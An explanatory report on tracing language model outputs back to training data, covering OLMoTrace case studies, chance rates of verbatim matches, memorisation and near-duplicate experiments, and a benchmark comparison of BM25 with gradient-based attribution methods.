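With the final settings, GPT-4o gave a relevance score of 2 or 3 to 63.3% of the first documents and 55.1% of the top five, so nearly half of the top five were off topic or too general. The early settings had reached 62.2% and 47.0%. Tuning therefore improved the top five but produced a relevant first document in only about one more conversation out of 98. One change, ranking spans by unigram probability instead of length, raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 49.4% to 52.9%.

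No human rated the results of the final settings. The 0.73 correlation is probably a little high, because the team chose the judge's model and prompt for their agreement with the expert. With only one expert, we also can't tell how often two people would agree. More importantly, the rubric measures whether a document is about the right topic, so a biography that says Curie never lived in Vienna could get a high score as a source for the false sentence above.

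### Three case studies and a false cutoff date

The first of three OLMoTrace case studies covers fact checking. An OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found ten documents with this wording. Users can open a document, follow the link to the original web page and decide whether to trust it. But OLMoTrace retrieves at most ten documents for any span, and because web corpora contain many duplicates, these ten may not be independent sources.

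The second is a story in the style of Tolkien. Its phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched fan fiction about hobbits, which shows that the phrase wasn't new but doesn't show where the model learned it.

The third is a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The model's solution includes the line 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and the same line appears in its post-training data. Ai2 suggests that the model could easily have memorised it. However, a model that had learned the general formula could write the same line, and the match covers only one step of the solution.

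In an example from Ai2's guide, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in post-training examples, and Ai2 then removed text about cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. The examples plausibly caused the error, because they contain the same specific, incorrect date. Retraining the 13-billion-parameter model without them would test this directly, but Ai2 doesn't report doing so.

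Liu and colleagues warn that retrieved documents are neither causes of an answer nor citations for it. The fact-checking example is hard to reconcile with this warning unless we treat the tool as a way to find pages to read.

### How people read the highlights

No controlled study seems to have examined how users interpret the highlights, so the evidence comes from individual reactions. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, to write his conference biography. The biography included false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents OLMoTrace listed were about him. One contained the matching phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" in a description of someone else.

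The way the tool selects spans probably explains this result. It keeps a fixed proportion of spans, even if none are distinctive, so almost any answer will have some highlights. Span unigram probability also treats words as independent. "Software" and "entrepreneur" are fairly rare in general text, so the phrase looks unusual, although it is a stock phrase in professional biographies.

A user called silviot on the discussion site Hacker News also found unrelated texts that shared up to six words with the answer. The user called this guesswork, not traceability, and thought Ai2 had presented the feature dishonestly. Ai2's publicity does claim more than the research paper. Willison quotes its claim that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* said readers could tell whether an answer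 came from memorised knowledge or "pure hallucination". This is wrong because a false sentence can consist entirely of matching phrases, as the Vienna example shows.

Other tools also blur the difference between similarity and influence. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface whose "Influence Tracing" feature retrieves documents from Dolma, an open corpus used for earlier OLMo models, by their embedding similarity to the user's prompt. Because the feature doesn't compare documents with the model's answer, it would list the same documents whatever the model had answered.

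### Which models' training data can outsiders search?

OLMoTrace works for any model if its operator has the full training data. At launch, it covered OLMo 2 in two sizes and OLMoE, a smaller Ai2 model. Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3 in November 2025. In the Olmo 3 technical report, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the release of the data from every training stage, including the pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens and the 9-trillion-token pool from which it came. It is unclear whether OLMoTrace covers Ai2's later open models, which include Olmo Hybrid, Bolmo and Olmicro, a set of five small models announced in November 2026 for studying how abilities develop during training.

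A few other developers also publish their training data. In its *Olmo 3* announcement, Ai2 calls a model *fully open* if its data, code and weights (the trained parameters) are all public, and gives Marin from Stanford and Apertus from Switzerland as examples. Ettinger and colleagues add K2-V2, from a project called LLM360. The largest recent release is K2 Horizon, a family of six models from IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. According to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), the largest of the six has 375 billion parameters. Anyone can in principle index such data to make it searchable, but this isn't always easy, because an index of trillions of tokens takes terabytes of storage.

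As a result, researchers often search whichever corpus already has a public index. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on models' self-descriptions, uses an infini-gram index of Dolma v1.7 to estimate how often phrases occur in OLMo 2's pretraining data. It acknowledges that Dolma v1.7 is only a proxy for that data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) uses a public inverted index of the same corpus and lists Dolma v1.7 as OLMo 2's pretraining data, although Ai2 names a different mix. Searching the wrong corpus can miss documents the model was trained on and return others it wasn't.

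Even one model family can require several indexes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the data for four sizes of OLMo 2, each with its own preference data (comparisons between better and worse answers). The list for the smallest model includes a training step that the researchers had to infer from documentation.

Open corpora also contain text from closed models. *Open and Shut*, a newsletter essay from 2026, points out that Olmo's developers used Qwen, whose training data isn't public, to generate mathematics problems, and used reasoning text from GPT-4. OLMoTrace can find such a passage in Olmo's training data, but nobody outside the companies that made those models can trace it further back.

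Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data for matches to its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, and neither do many developers who let people download their models. Outsiders can search public web crawls for phrases from a closed model's answer, but the model may not have trained on the pages they find, and its training data may include text that the crawls lack. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that the AI company Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples. Outsiders can't do the same for closed models.

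Ai2 could read the training examples that gave OLMo 2 the wrong knowledge cutoff date. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a 2026 blog post, instead estimates the cutoffs of closed models by asking them multiple-choice questions about events on particular days and looking for the date at which their error rates rise. The results suggest that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards share a pretraining run with data up to about December 2025. The author stresses that this is an estimate, and it assumes that the model finished pretraining soon after its data ended.

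## When does a verbatim match show that a model copied?

A model copies a text if it reproduces the text's wording because it trained on that text or another copy of it. A match alone doesn't show copying, because some phrases are so common that any fluent writer would produce them. To judge a match, we need to know how often similar matches occur when nobody is copying.

### How many matches would occur by chance?

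The simplest estimate treats a corpus as a string of independent random tokens. A phrase of n tokens then has an expected count of about

N × p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the corpus, and the rest is the span unigram probability that OLMoTrace uses to pick out unusual spans. Suppose that the corpus has 4.6 trillion tokens and that each token in the phrase has a probability of one in a thousand:

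| Length of phrase | Expected count |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 4,600 |
| 4 tokens | 4.6 |
| 5 tokens | 0.0046 |
| 6 tokens | 0.0000046 |

A given four-token phrase would almost certainly occur somewhere in this corpus, while a given five-token phrase would have about a 0.5% chance. But a 450-token answer contains 446 overlapping five-token phrases, so we should expect about two of them to match by chance (446 × 0.0046 ≈ 2). For six-token phrases, the expected number of matches in the whole answer is only 0.002.

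A six-token match would be strong evidence of copying if tokens occurred independently, but real phrases recur far more often than that because each word makes certain others likely to follow. Suppose the first token of a ten-token stock phrase has a probability of one in a thousand, and each later token has a one-in-five chance of following the ones before it. The expected count in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens is then 4.6 trillion × 0.001 × 0.2⁹, or about 2,400. If the ten tokens were independent, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the expected count would be 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

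People also copy each other, so even long strings can be common. *Koala* reports that about 5% of the test questions in PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, contain a string of 25 to 50 words that occurs at least a thousand times in the pretraining data.

No simple formula captures all this, so researchers measure how much human writing matches a corpus that doesn't contain it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that Wikipedia articles that were not in the Pile still shared 32.5% of their 7-grams with it on average. The figure was 39.3% for scientific papers from ArXiv and 41.0% for medical papers from PubMed Central. If a third of the 7-grams in a model's encyclopedia article match the Pile, the article therefore overlaps with it about as much as human-written ones do.

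The best baseline is human text of the same genre as the model's output, written after the corpus was collected. Older text may be in the corpus and so match itself. The genre should be the same because formulaic genres match the corpus more than others do, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

### How much do models and people overlap with existing text?

RAVEN, a 2023 project by McCoy and colleagues, treated copying as the opposite of novelty and measured how much of a model's output was absent from its training data. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues used their search tool, Rusty-DAWG, to compare the novelty of n-grams in model and human text. They measured the percentage of n-grams of a given length that also occur in a reference corpus.

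Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, instead measured how much of a text can be assembled from existing snippets of different lengths. Their *L-uniqueness* is the share of words that aren't part of any matching run of L or more words. The false sentence from the OLMoTrace example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Vienna in 1891", has 12 words, and the three documents match runs of six, nine and five words. At L = 5, the runs cover every word, so the uniqueness is 0. At L = 7, only the nine-word run counts, which leaves three words uncovered and a uniqueness of 0.25. At L = 10, no run is long enough to count, so the uniqueness is 1. The *Creativity Index* adds up these values over a range of L.

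Lu and colleagues had five models, including ChatGPT and OLMo, continue novels, poems and speeches from an opening sentence, then compared the results with published human writing, using RedPajama as the reference corpus. The human texts had a Creativity Index 52% higher than the models' in novels, 31% higher in poetry and 115% higher in speeches. Instructions such as "be bold and creative" made no significant difference to ChatGPT's score. The models' matches were also concentrated in fewer sources. About 13 documents covered half the matched words in the average machine text, compared with 41 for human texts.

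This gap doesn't directly measure copying. The human texts came from professional authors and famous speakers, whose phrasing is probably less conventional than most people's. Many of the texts were older than the corpus, so the team removed any document that copied, quoted or cited them. This was necessary but may have favoured the humans, because the team compared the models' texts with the whole corpus. Copying alone also doesn't easily explain the effect of post-training. Training on human preferences lowered the models' index by 30% on exact matches, but by only 9% when close paraphrases counted too. Lu and colleagues suspect that this training pushed models towards a style people like, which would mean more stock phrases without any particular source.

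Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) provide a fairer human baseline in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google ordinary requests, such as a travel blog post or a tutorial, and searched for matches to the answers in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted a character as reproduced if it fell within a string of at least 50 characters (about nine words) that also occurred in the web text, and they discounted wording the model could have taken from the prompt. For comparison, they used short stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training cutoffs.

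On average, 7% to 15% of a model's text was reproduced, depending on the model. The figure for the typical human text was zero in all three genres. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles reached 27%. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

The human film reviews averaged over 7% matching text despite a median of zero, which at first made them look like an exception. The team checked the 135 reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched and found that 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site and 21 from other websites. Human baselines can thus contain plagiarism, and recent ones may also contain chatbot text. Both would make the gap between people and models look smaller than it is.

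Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news articles about events from before and after the end of their training data. The overlap was nearly twice as high for the earlier events, which they take as a sign of memorisation. But the web text they searched would contain names, places and quotations from many of the earlier events and not from the later ones, so a human reporter's articles would probably show some of the same difference.

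The matching strings included a cliché from a Llama model, "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", and a fragment from GPT-4o about the frequency of microwaves that appeared on only a handful of web pages. Both count equally toward an overlap rate, so the rate can show that a model reuses more existing wording than people do, but not how much of that wording comes from particular documents.

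### Newer overlap studies

Several recent studies check for copying from one known text instead of searching the whole web. *StoryScope* (2026) compared 50,672 stories generated by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human stories. It flagged a pair if the two stories shared a 13-gram beyond what shuffled pairs of human stories would share. It flagged 0.70% of the pairs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.43% for Kimi K2.5 to 1.17% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are low partly because the test is much narrower than a web search, so a story could contain long passages from other books without being flagged.

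*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) uses a similar control. GPT models wrote research papers from only the title and abstract of a real one. The generated papers shared almost no 13-grams with the rest of the real paper, and none with an unrelated paper from the same collection. GPT-4o's slightly higher overlap probably came from the abstract in its prompt. A filter was meant to remove phrases from the abstract, but it missed some because line breaks and hyphens differed in the PDF. Such matches could be mistaken for memorised text.

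People also repeat themselves. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), two sets of product reviews by the same author had 58 exact matches, although the products were different. Each review that Claude Opus wrote in imitation of one set had 11 to 17 matches with it. Some of the difference may be due to length, because the human figure compares two whole sets of reviews, while the model figures compare a set with a single generated review.

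Other studies question whether novelty is worth measuring on its own. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in stories by people and models. Among the quarter of expressions most novel relative to OLMo's training data, about 91% of judgements did not rate the expression as creative. Many novel phrases don't make sense in context, and an author can use a familiar phrase in an original way. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore combines the share of unseen n-grams with a quality score. In tests of OLMo and Pythia models, larger models and post-training raised the combined score, but most attempts to increase novelty by changing how a model generates text also lowered quality.

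### Completing a text that was removed from the training data

If a model is given the first half of a long passage and reproduces the second half exactly, it seems safe to conclude that it trained on the passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by retraining models. (This is a different Liu from the one who led infini-gram and OLMoTrace.) The experiment had four steps:

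1. They trained GPT-2-style models on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 documents.
3. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and gave it the same prompts.

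The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. Liu and colleagues then tried stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of text that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences. The strictest filter, which matched runs of five tokens, left about 1% of the completions.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen any of them verbatim. Neither percentage applies to text in general. Liu and colleagues, for example, started with sequences that a model had already completed, and took them all from the beginnings of documents, where websites often put standard text.

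### Near-duplicates and fragments

A model can still complete some sequences after their exact copies are deleted from its training data, mainly because *near-duplicates*, copies with small differences, remain. A filter that deletes only exact copies of a 50-token sequence leaves any version with one changed word. Liu and colleagues randomly chose a few sequences that a model trained on the filtered data could still complete, searched for near-duplicates in that data, and found some for each sequence.

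Many of the sequences were boilerplate. One came from a genealogy website's page about the Irish McSweeney family. The page has questions about the family's origins and coat of arms, and the site presumably has similar pages for other surnames. A model that has learned the template can fill in "McSweeney" from the prompt, even if it was never trained on the McSweeney page.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a model can learn a text from sources that an exact search wouldn't identify as copies. It doesn't suggest that models produce long, unusual texts by coincidence, because they found no case in which a model reproduced a distinctive passage without training on something close to it. The few completions that remained after the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

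Fragments of a sentence can also help a model reproduce it, because the model only has to predict one token at a time. Suppose one page contains "ask not what your country can" and another contains "your country can do for you". Neither page has the whole sentence, but the fragments overlap at "your country can", so a model could learn to continue from one into the other.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on deliberately damaged versions of recent texts, with up to 2,000 versions per text. The texts were about 250 tokens long and included a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. The models mostly failed to learn a text from 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens. Replacing about half of the tokens with random ones worked very well, and even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the text exactly. Because each version loses different tokens, the correct token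 at any position appears in about half of the versions, while a random replacement rarely appears twice. The model can therefore learn to ignore the noise. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked in most settings, because it changes the tokens without changing the words.

Near-duplicates also strengthen the memory of the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted artificial 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then measured how well the model's loss distinguished the inserted sequences from similar ones it hadn't seen. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation:

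| Sequences inserted in the book | Score |
|---|---|
| The original once | 0.59 |
| The original and 9 versions with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| The original and 9 versions with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| The original 10 times | 0.90 |

The versions with four changes had about 90% of the effect of exact repetition. In later work by the same group, near-duplicates with 10% of their text changed had 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies, according to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*.

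Such near-duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues took 2,000 sequences of 100 tokens that each occur between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile. Almost 30% had at least one version with four or fewer tokens changed, and for 10% of the sequences these versions outnumbered the exact copies. Both figures are minimums, because the team looked for altered versions only among sequences that occurred more than once. Counting only exact matches can therefore miss more than half of a passage's exact and near-exact copies.

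### What does it mean for a text to be in the training data?

These results are a problem for a common definition that counts a text as a *member* of a training set if the two share at least one n-gram, for some chosen n. Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions have leaked into training data. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens when it checked Llama 3.

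If n is small, the definition includes far too much text. Wikipedia articles outside the Pile share about a third of their 7-grams with it, so a rule that requires only one shared 7-gram would count nearly all of them as members. The filter that deleted exact copies of the sequences removed about 0.05% of the training data, or roughly 17 million tokens, but the one that deleted everything sharing a 5-gram with them removed 31%, or roughly 10 billion tokens. Most of that must have been unrelated text.

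If n is large, the definition leaves out near-duplicates from which the model learns almost as much as it does from exact copies. No choice of n avoids both errors, and the new model could complete some sequences even after the 5-gram filter was applied.

Liu and colleagues argue that a better measure of similarity would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because a definition based on overlap doesn't account for how people make a dataset. Anyone who produces 2,000 damaged versions of an article must have the article, so its information enters the training data even though no long run of its tokens does. A dishonest developer could train on test questions in this way and still report that a standard overlap check found nothing.

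The same gap affects attempts to remove text. *Unlearning*, the effort to remove something a model has learned, is usually judged against retraining the model without the document. But if a publisher gets one article removed, the model may still be able to reproduce it from reposts and excerpts. A model's ability to complete an article is good evidence that it trained on the article's wording in some form, but not that it trained on the publisher's own page.

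### Four examples

The Llama model's line about things getting worse is a stock phrase. Its exact match in web text shows only that the phrase isn't new. So many pages contain it that none is a plausible source, and a person could write it without having read any of them. A stock phrase can still reveal something about the kind of text a model trained on. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) gives the example of a phrase from the American law school admission test, "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". Finding it in training data suggests that the data contains questions from this test or similar ones, but doesn't show that the data contains any particular question.

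One of the models that Aerni and colleagues tested produced the famous film line "I'm as mad as hell, and I'm not going to take this anymore!" Unlike a cliché, this line has a known origin, and a model is very unlikely to invent it. If the prompt didn't contain the line, we can conclude that the model learned it from training text. We can't tell which text, because reviews, articles and lists of quotations all repeat it, often with small variations. Removing any one of them from the training data would probably not change the output. Whether reproducing the line is a problem depends on how the model presents it. In their tests, models credited some quotations correctly but gave others the wrong source or none.

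**A rare long passage** is the strongest case for copying. Suppose a 50-token passage is quite predictable, with each token having a one-in-three chance of following the ones before it. The chance of the passage appearing by coincidence in 4.6 trillion tokens is still less than one in a hundred billion. A match of this length almost always means that the model and the document share a source. Claude 3 Opus, for example, reproduced 1,170 characters of Wikipedia's article on black holes in response to an ordinary request.

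Before concluding that the model copied the passage from a particular document, we should rule out three alternatives. First, the prompt may have contained the text. Second, the passage may be a template or a standard piece of code, and six of the nine longest matches that Aerni and colleagues examined contained code. We can check for this by giving the same opening to a model that has never seen the passage. If that model also completes it, the text is probably predictable. Third, other copies or near-duplicates may exist, as they do for most Wikipedia articles. If we rule out the first two, we can conclude that the model trained on this wording, but we can name the document only if no other version was in the training data.

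The prompt also affects how much we can infer about normal use from a match. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a 127-page exhibit from The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. GPT-4 reproduced large parts of the newspaper's articles when prompted with their opening sentences. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised the articles' wording, but it doesn't show how often users would see such passages if they didn't supply the opening sentences.

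Authors can create a rare passage on purpose. Shilov and colleagues designed their artificial sequences as *copyright traps*, which an author hides in a text before publishing it. Since the author knows nobody else has used the sequence, a model that predicts it unusually well was probably trained on that author's work. Changing a few tokens in each copy makes developers less likely to remove the traps along with other duplicates.

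If a model restates a paragraph from an article sentence by sentence, without sharing any run of more than three or four words, an exact search finds nothing useful, but the model may still have copied the paragraph. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) points out that n-gram measures may count such a paraphrase as novel, and instead compares the output with the entire pretraining corpus by meaning.

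When Lu and colleagues counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap between human and machine novels rose from 52% to 103%. This suggests that the models were closer to existing text than exact matching had indicated. But similar meaning is weaker evidence of a source than identical wording. For example, hundreds of articles may explain black holes in the same order because that order is natural.

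Distinctive content, such as the incorrect cutoff date that OLMo 2 shared with its post-training examples, can be better evidence of copying than similar phrasing. Such an error points to a particular document only if no other training document contains it. Without a detail like this, a paraphrase can show that a document supports the output, but not that the model copied from that document.

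## How well does BM25 find the documents that state a fact?

A document can state a fact in different words from the model's, so a search can't rely on exact phrases. BM25 instead looks for shared words, especially rare ones, and ignores their order. Researchers at City University in London developed it for a search system in the 1990s. Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25 ranked fact-stating sentences better than the gradient-based method they tested, even though BM25 uses no information about the model that produced the output.

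### The BM25 formula

The score of a document D is a sum over the words t in the query:

score(D) = Σ IDF(t) × TF(t, D)

The first factor is the *inverse document frequency*, which depends on how rare the word is. If n of the N documents in the corpus contain the word, then

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

An older version, which *Integrating the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene* (2009) calls classical, leaves out the "1 +" and so gives a negative weight to any word that occurs in more than half of the documents. Containing the word "the" could therefore lower a document's score.

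The second factor depends on f, the number of times the document contains the word, and on the document's length:

TF(t, D) = f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The settings k₁ and b are usually fixed in advance. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), which uses BM25 to match lines on shop receipts to products, sets k₁ to 1.2 and b to 0.75. The examples below use the same values.

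In a document of average length, a word that occurs once has a TF of 1. Two occurrences give 1.375, four give 1.69, and TF never exceeds 2.2. This levelling off is called *term saturation*. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) contrasts it with TF-IDF, an older formula in which ten occurrences count ten times as much as one.

*Length normalisation* reduces the scores of long documents, which match more queries by accident because they contain more words. The parameter b sets its strength, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). If the average document has eight words, a single occurrence of "Curie" has a TF of 1 in an eight-word sentence but only 0.21 in an 80-word paragraph.

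### Three documents for the Curie query

Suppose the query is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". It includes the model's answer as well as the prompt, so BM25 can look for "Warsaw" directly. Suppose also that the corpus consists of a million short documents with an average length of eight words:

| Word | Documents that contain it | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Curie | 100 | 9.21 |
| Warsaw | 1,000 | 6.91 |
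| Marie | 2,000 | 6.21 |
| born | 20,000 | 3.91 |
| was | 300,000 | 1.20 |
| in | 500,000 | 0.69 |

Three of the documents then score as follows:

| Document | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | 9.21 + 6.91 + 6.21 + 3.91 + 1.20 + (0.69 × 1.375) | 28.4 |
| Warsaw hotels, Warsaw flats, Warsaw tours, Warsaw jobs | 6.91 × 1.69 | 11.7 |
| The only person to win Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry is a native of Poland's capital. | 0.69 × 0.66 | 0.5 |

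The first document scores highest by a wide margin, and its three rarest words provide almost four-fifths of its score. The advertisement uses "Warsaw" four times, but this adds less than twice as much to its score as a single mention would. The third document supports the answer, but the only word it shares with the query is "in", and the document's length reduces that word's already small contribution.

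BM25 also doesn't measure whether a document agrees with the query. The quiz page that prints "True or false: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score 26.8, just below the true statement. The false statement "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would score 23.6, about twice as much as the advertisement. BM25 finds supporting documents only when they share distinctive words with the query.

### Fine-tuning a model on known facts

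To test BM25 against other methods, we need to know which documents taught the model a fact, and nobody can label a whole pretraining corpus that way. Akyürek and colleagues looked for facts that a pretrained model didn't know, fine-tuned it on sentences that state them, and counted those sentences as the correct documents. They call this *novel fact injection*.

The model was mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters that fills in missing parts of a text. The facts came from TREx, a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, each labelled with the facts it expresses. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marie Curie", "born in" and "Warsaw". The team made two training examples from each fact in a sentence, blanking out the subject in one and the object in the other. This produced 1.56 million examples from about 448,000 sentences.

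The queries came from LAMA, a separate set of 31,479 simple sentences built from templates, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". A TREx sentence counts as correct for a query if it is labeled with the same fact. Because the same TREx sentence can appear with different blanks, the team scored each one by its highest-scoring version. They named the benchmark FTRACE-TREx.

The right answer was among the model's top three guesses for 24.3% of the queries before fine-tuning and 47.4% afterwards. The main comparison uses only queries for which the right answer moved from outside the top three to first place after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must have contributed to these answers.

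Fine-tuning may not have contributed everything, because mT5's pretraining data includes all of Wikipedia and the model had probably seen many of the same sentences before. "Novel" here means only that the answer wasn't among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the model may already have been close to producing some answers, in which case fine-tuning needed to change it very little.

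### A candidate set that can only flatter the neural methods

Gradient-based methods were too slow to run on all 1.56 million examples. Scoring a few hundred examples for a single query took about 15 minutes on graphics processors. At that rate, scoring the full set would take around six weeks per query. The team therefore asked each method to rank a smaller set of candidates:

- all the correct examples for the query
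- the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 random examples from the whole training set

The last three groups supply the distractors. BM25's top 100 share a lot of wording with the query, so they can mislead a method that relies on word overlap. The examples with the same answer are included because gradient-based methods tend to favour them. For a query about the BBC, these would be other sentences in which the missing words are "BBC".

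Leaving wrong documents out of the candidates can raise a method's MRR but can't lower it. Suppose TracIn would rank the first correct sentence 50th in the full training set, but 45 of the 49 sentences above it aren't among the candidates. The correct sentence moves up to fifth place, and the query's reciprocal rank rises from 0.02 to 0.2. The effect can be much larger. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK's MRR collapsed when they searched 19.6 million sentences.

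BM25 gets almost no such help, because the candidates include everything in its own top 100. If its first correct sentence is in seventh place in the full set, the six wrong sentences above it are also candidates, so it stays in seventh place. The only exception is a query with no correct sentence in BM25's top 100, and such a query adds less than 0.01 to the average.

The comparison is therefore designed to favor the neural methods. A neural method that loses to BM25 on the candidates would also lose in a search of the full training set, but one that wins on the candidates might still lose in the full search.

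### Results on real facts

The team compared BM25 with TracIn and with *representation similarity* (RepSim), which compares the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. They tried many settings for both neural methods and reported the best. For BM25, they used the default settings of a public software package. The package uses a variant called BM25+, which adds a term to the formula. As the paper prints the formula, this term adds the same amount to every document's score, so it doesn't change the ranking.

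The table gives averages over three random samples of 200 queries, with both measures multiplied by 100:

| Method | Model or checkpoints used | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | 77.55 | 60.89 |
| TracIn | Pretraining | 62.38 | 57.54 |
| TracIn | Fine-tuning | 48.56 | 56.02 |
| RepSim | Pretrained | 60.59 | 54.91 |
| RepSim | Fine-tuned | 64.29 | 57.89 |
| TracIn and RepSim combined | Pretraining | 67.66 | 61.59 |
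| TracIn and RepSim combined | Fine-tuning | 58.52 | 61.72 |
| Any example with the same answer | None | 14.50 | 10.32 |

BM25 has the highest MRR by almost ten points, even though the candidate set favours the other methods. A query scores at most 50 if its top-ranked sentence is wrong, so BM25 must have ranked a correct sentence first for at least 55% of the queries. Its MRR was also higher on a separate group of facts that the model had learned during pretraining, at 77.62 against 65.91 for the best combination.

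In the paper's table, the best neural combination scores slightly higher than BM25 on Recall@10 (61.72 against 60.89), which contradicts the statement in its text that BM25 beat the neural methods on both measures. A difference this small could easily be chance, and the neural score is again an upper bound. BM25 was clearly better only at getting one correct sentence to the top, since the combined method found about as many correct sentences in its top ten.

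TracIn did worse with checkpoints from fine-tuning, when the model learned these facts, than with checkpoints from pretraining. We would expect the opposite if its scores reflected which examples taught the model each fact. Its results also depended heavily on settings. For the pretraining checkpoints, TracIn's MRR fell by about 33 points if the team didn't scale all gradients to the same length, and by about 25 if they included the marker that ends each answer.

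Both neural methods worked best when Akyürek and colleagues used only the model's embedding layer, which first turns tokens into vectors. They take this as a sign that much of representation similarity's success comes from matching similar words. If so, that method was partly matching words as BM25 does, but less precisely.

### What the retrieved sentences look like

For "Mishal Husain works for ___", all three methods ranked the same sentence first. It says that the BBC broadcast a series called *Star Spell* and that Husain took over as its word pronouncer. TracIn's second result was about Tasneem Zehra Husain, a physicist in Lahore, and RepSim's was about a BBC comedy, *The Vicar of Dibley*. BM25's second result was another version of the *Star Spell* sentence, and its third was about a man who works for the BBC.

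For "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", where the answer is "piano", BM25's top three results were all versions of one sentence about the composer. TracIn returned sentences about Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray and a church on Leighton Road, which share only part of the composer's name.

These examples also show that the benchmark's labels are imprecise. The sentence about Kenneth Leighton says he *wrote* a prize-winning piano piece, but it is labeled as stating that he *plays* the piano. The *Star Spell* sentence makes it likely that Husain worked for the BBC but doesn't quite say so. The labels come from TREx's semi-automatic annotation, and Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that some may be wrong. A method can therefore get credit for finding a sentence that only mentions the fact's subject and object together, which is what BM25 does best.

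### Results on invented facts

Real facts put the neural methods at a disadvantage in two ways. First, a model may already have learned a fact before fine-tuning, which leaves little gradient for TracIn to measure. (This gradient *saturation* is unrelated to term saturation in BM25.) Second, the queries and the Wikipedia sentences often use the same names and phrases, which helps BM25. To remove both disadvantages, Akyürek and colleagues built a second benchmark, FTRACE-SYNTH, from facts that no model could have learned beforehand.

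It has 5,000 invented entities, each with four names based on its number. The fourth entity, for example, can appear as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". The 37 relations come from the first benchmark, and each has two wordings, such as "was born in" and "birth place is". The team combined entities and relations into 50,000 random facts and 3.19 million training examples that each state two facts. The model answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% after.

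On this benchmark, the order reversed:

| Method | MRR | Share of top ten that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.0% |
| TracIn | 100.00 | 99.5% |
| RepSim | 99.58 | 97.1% |

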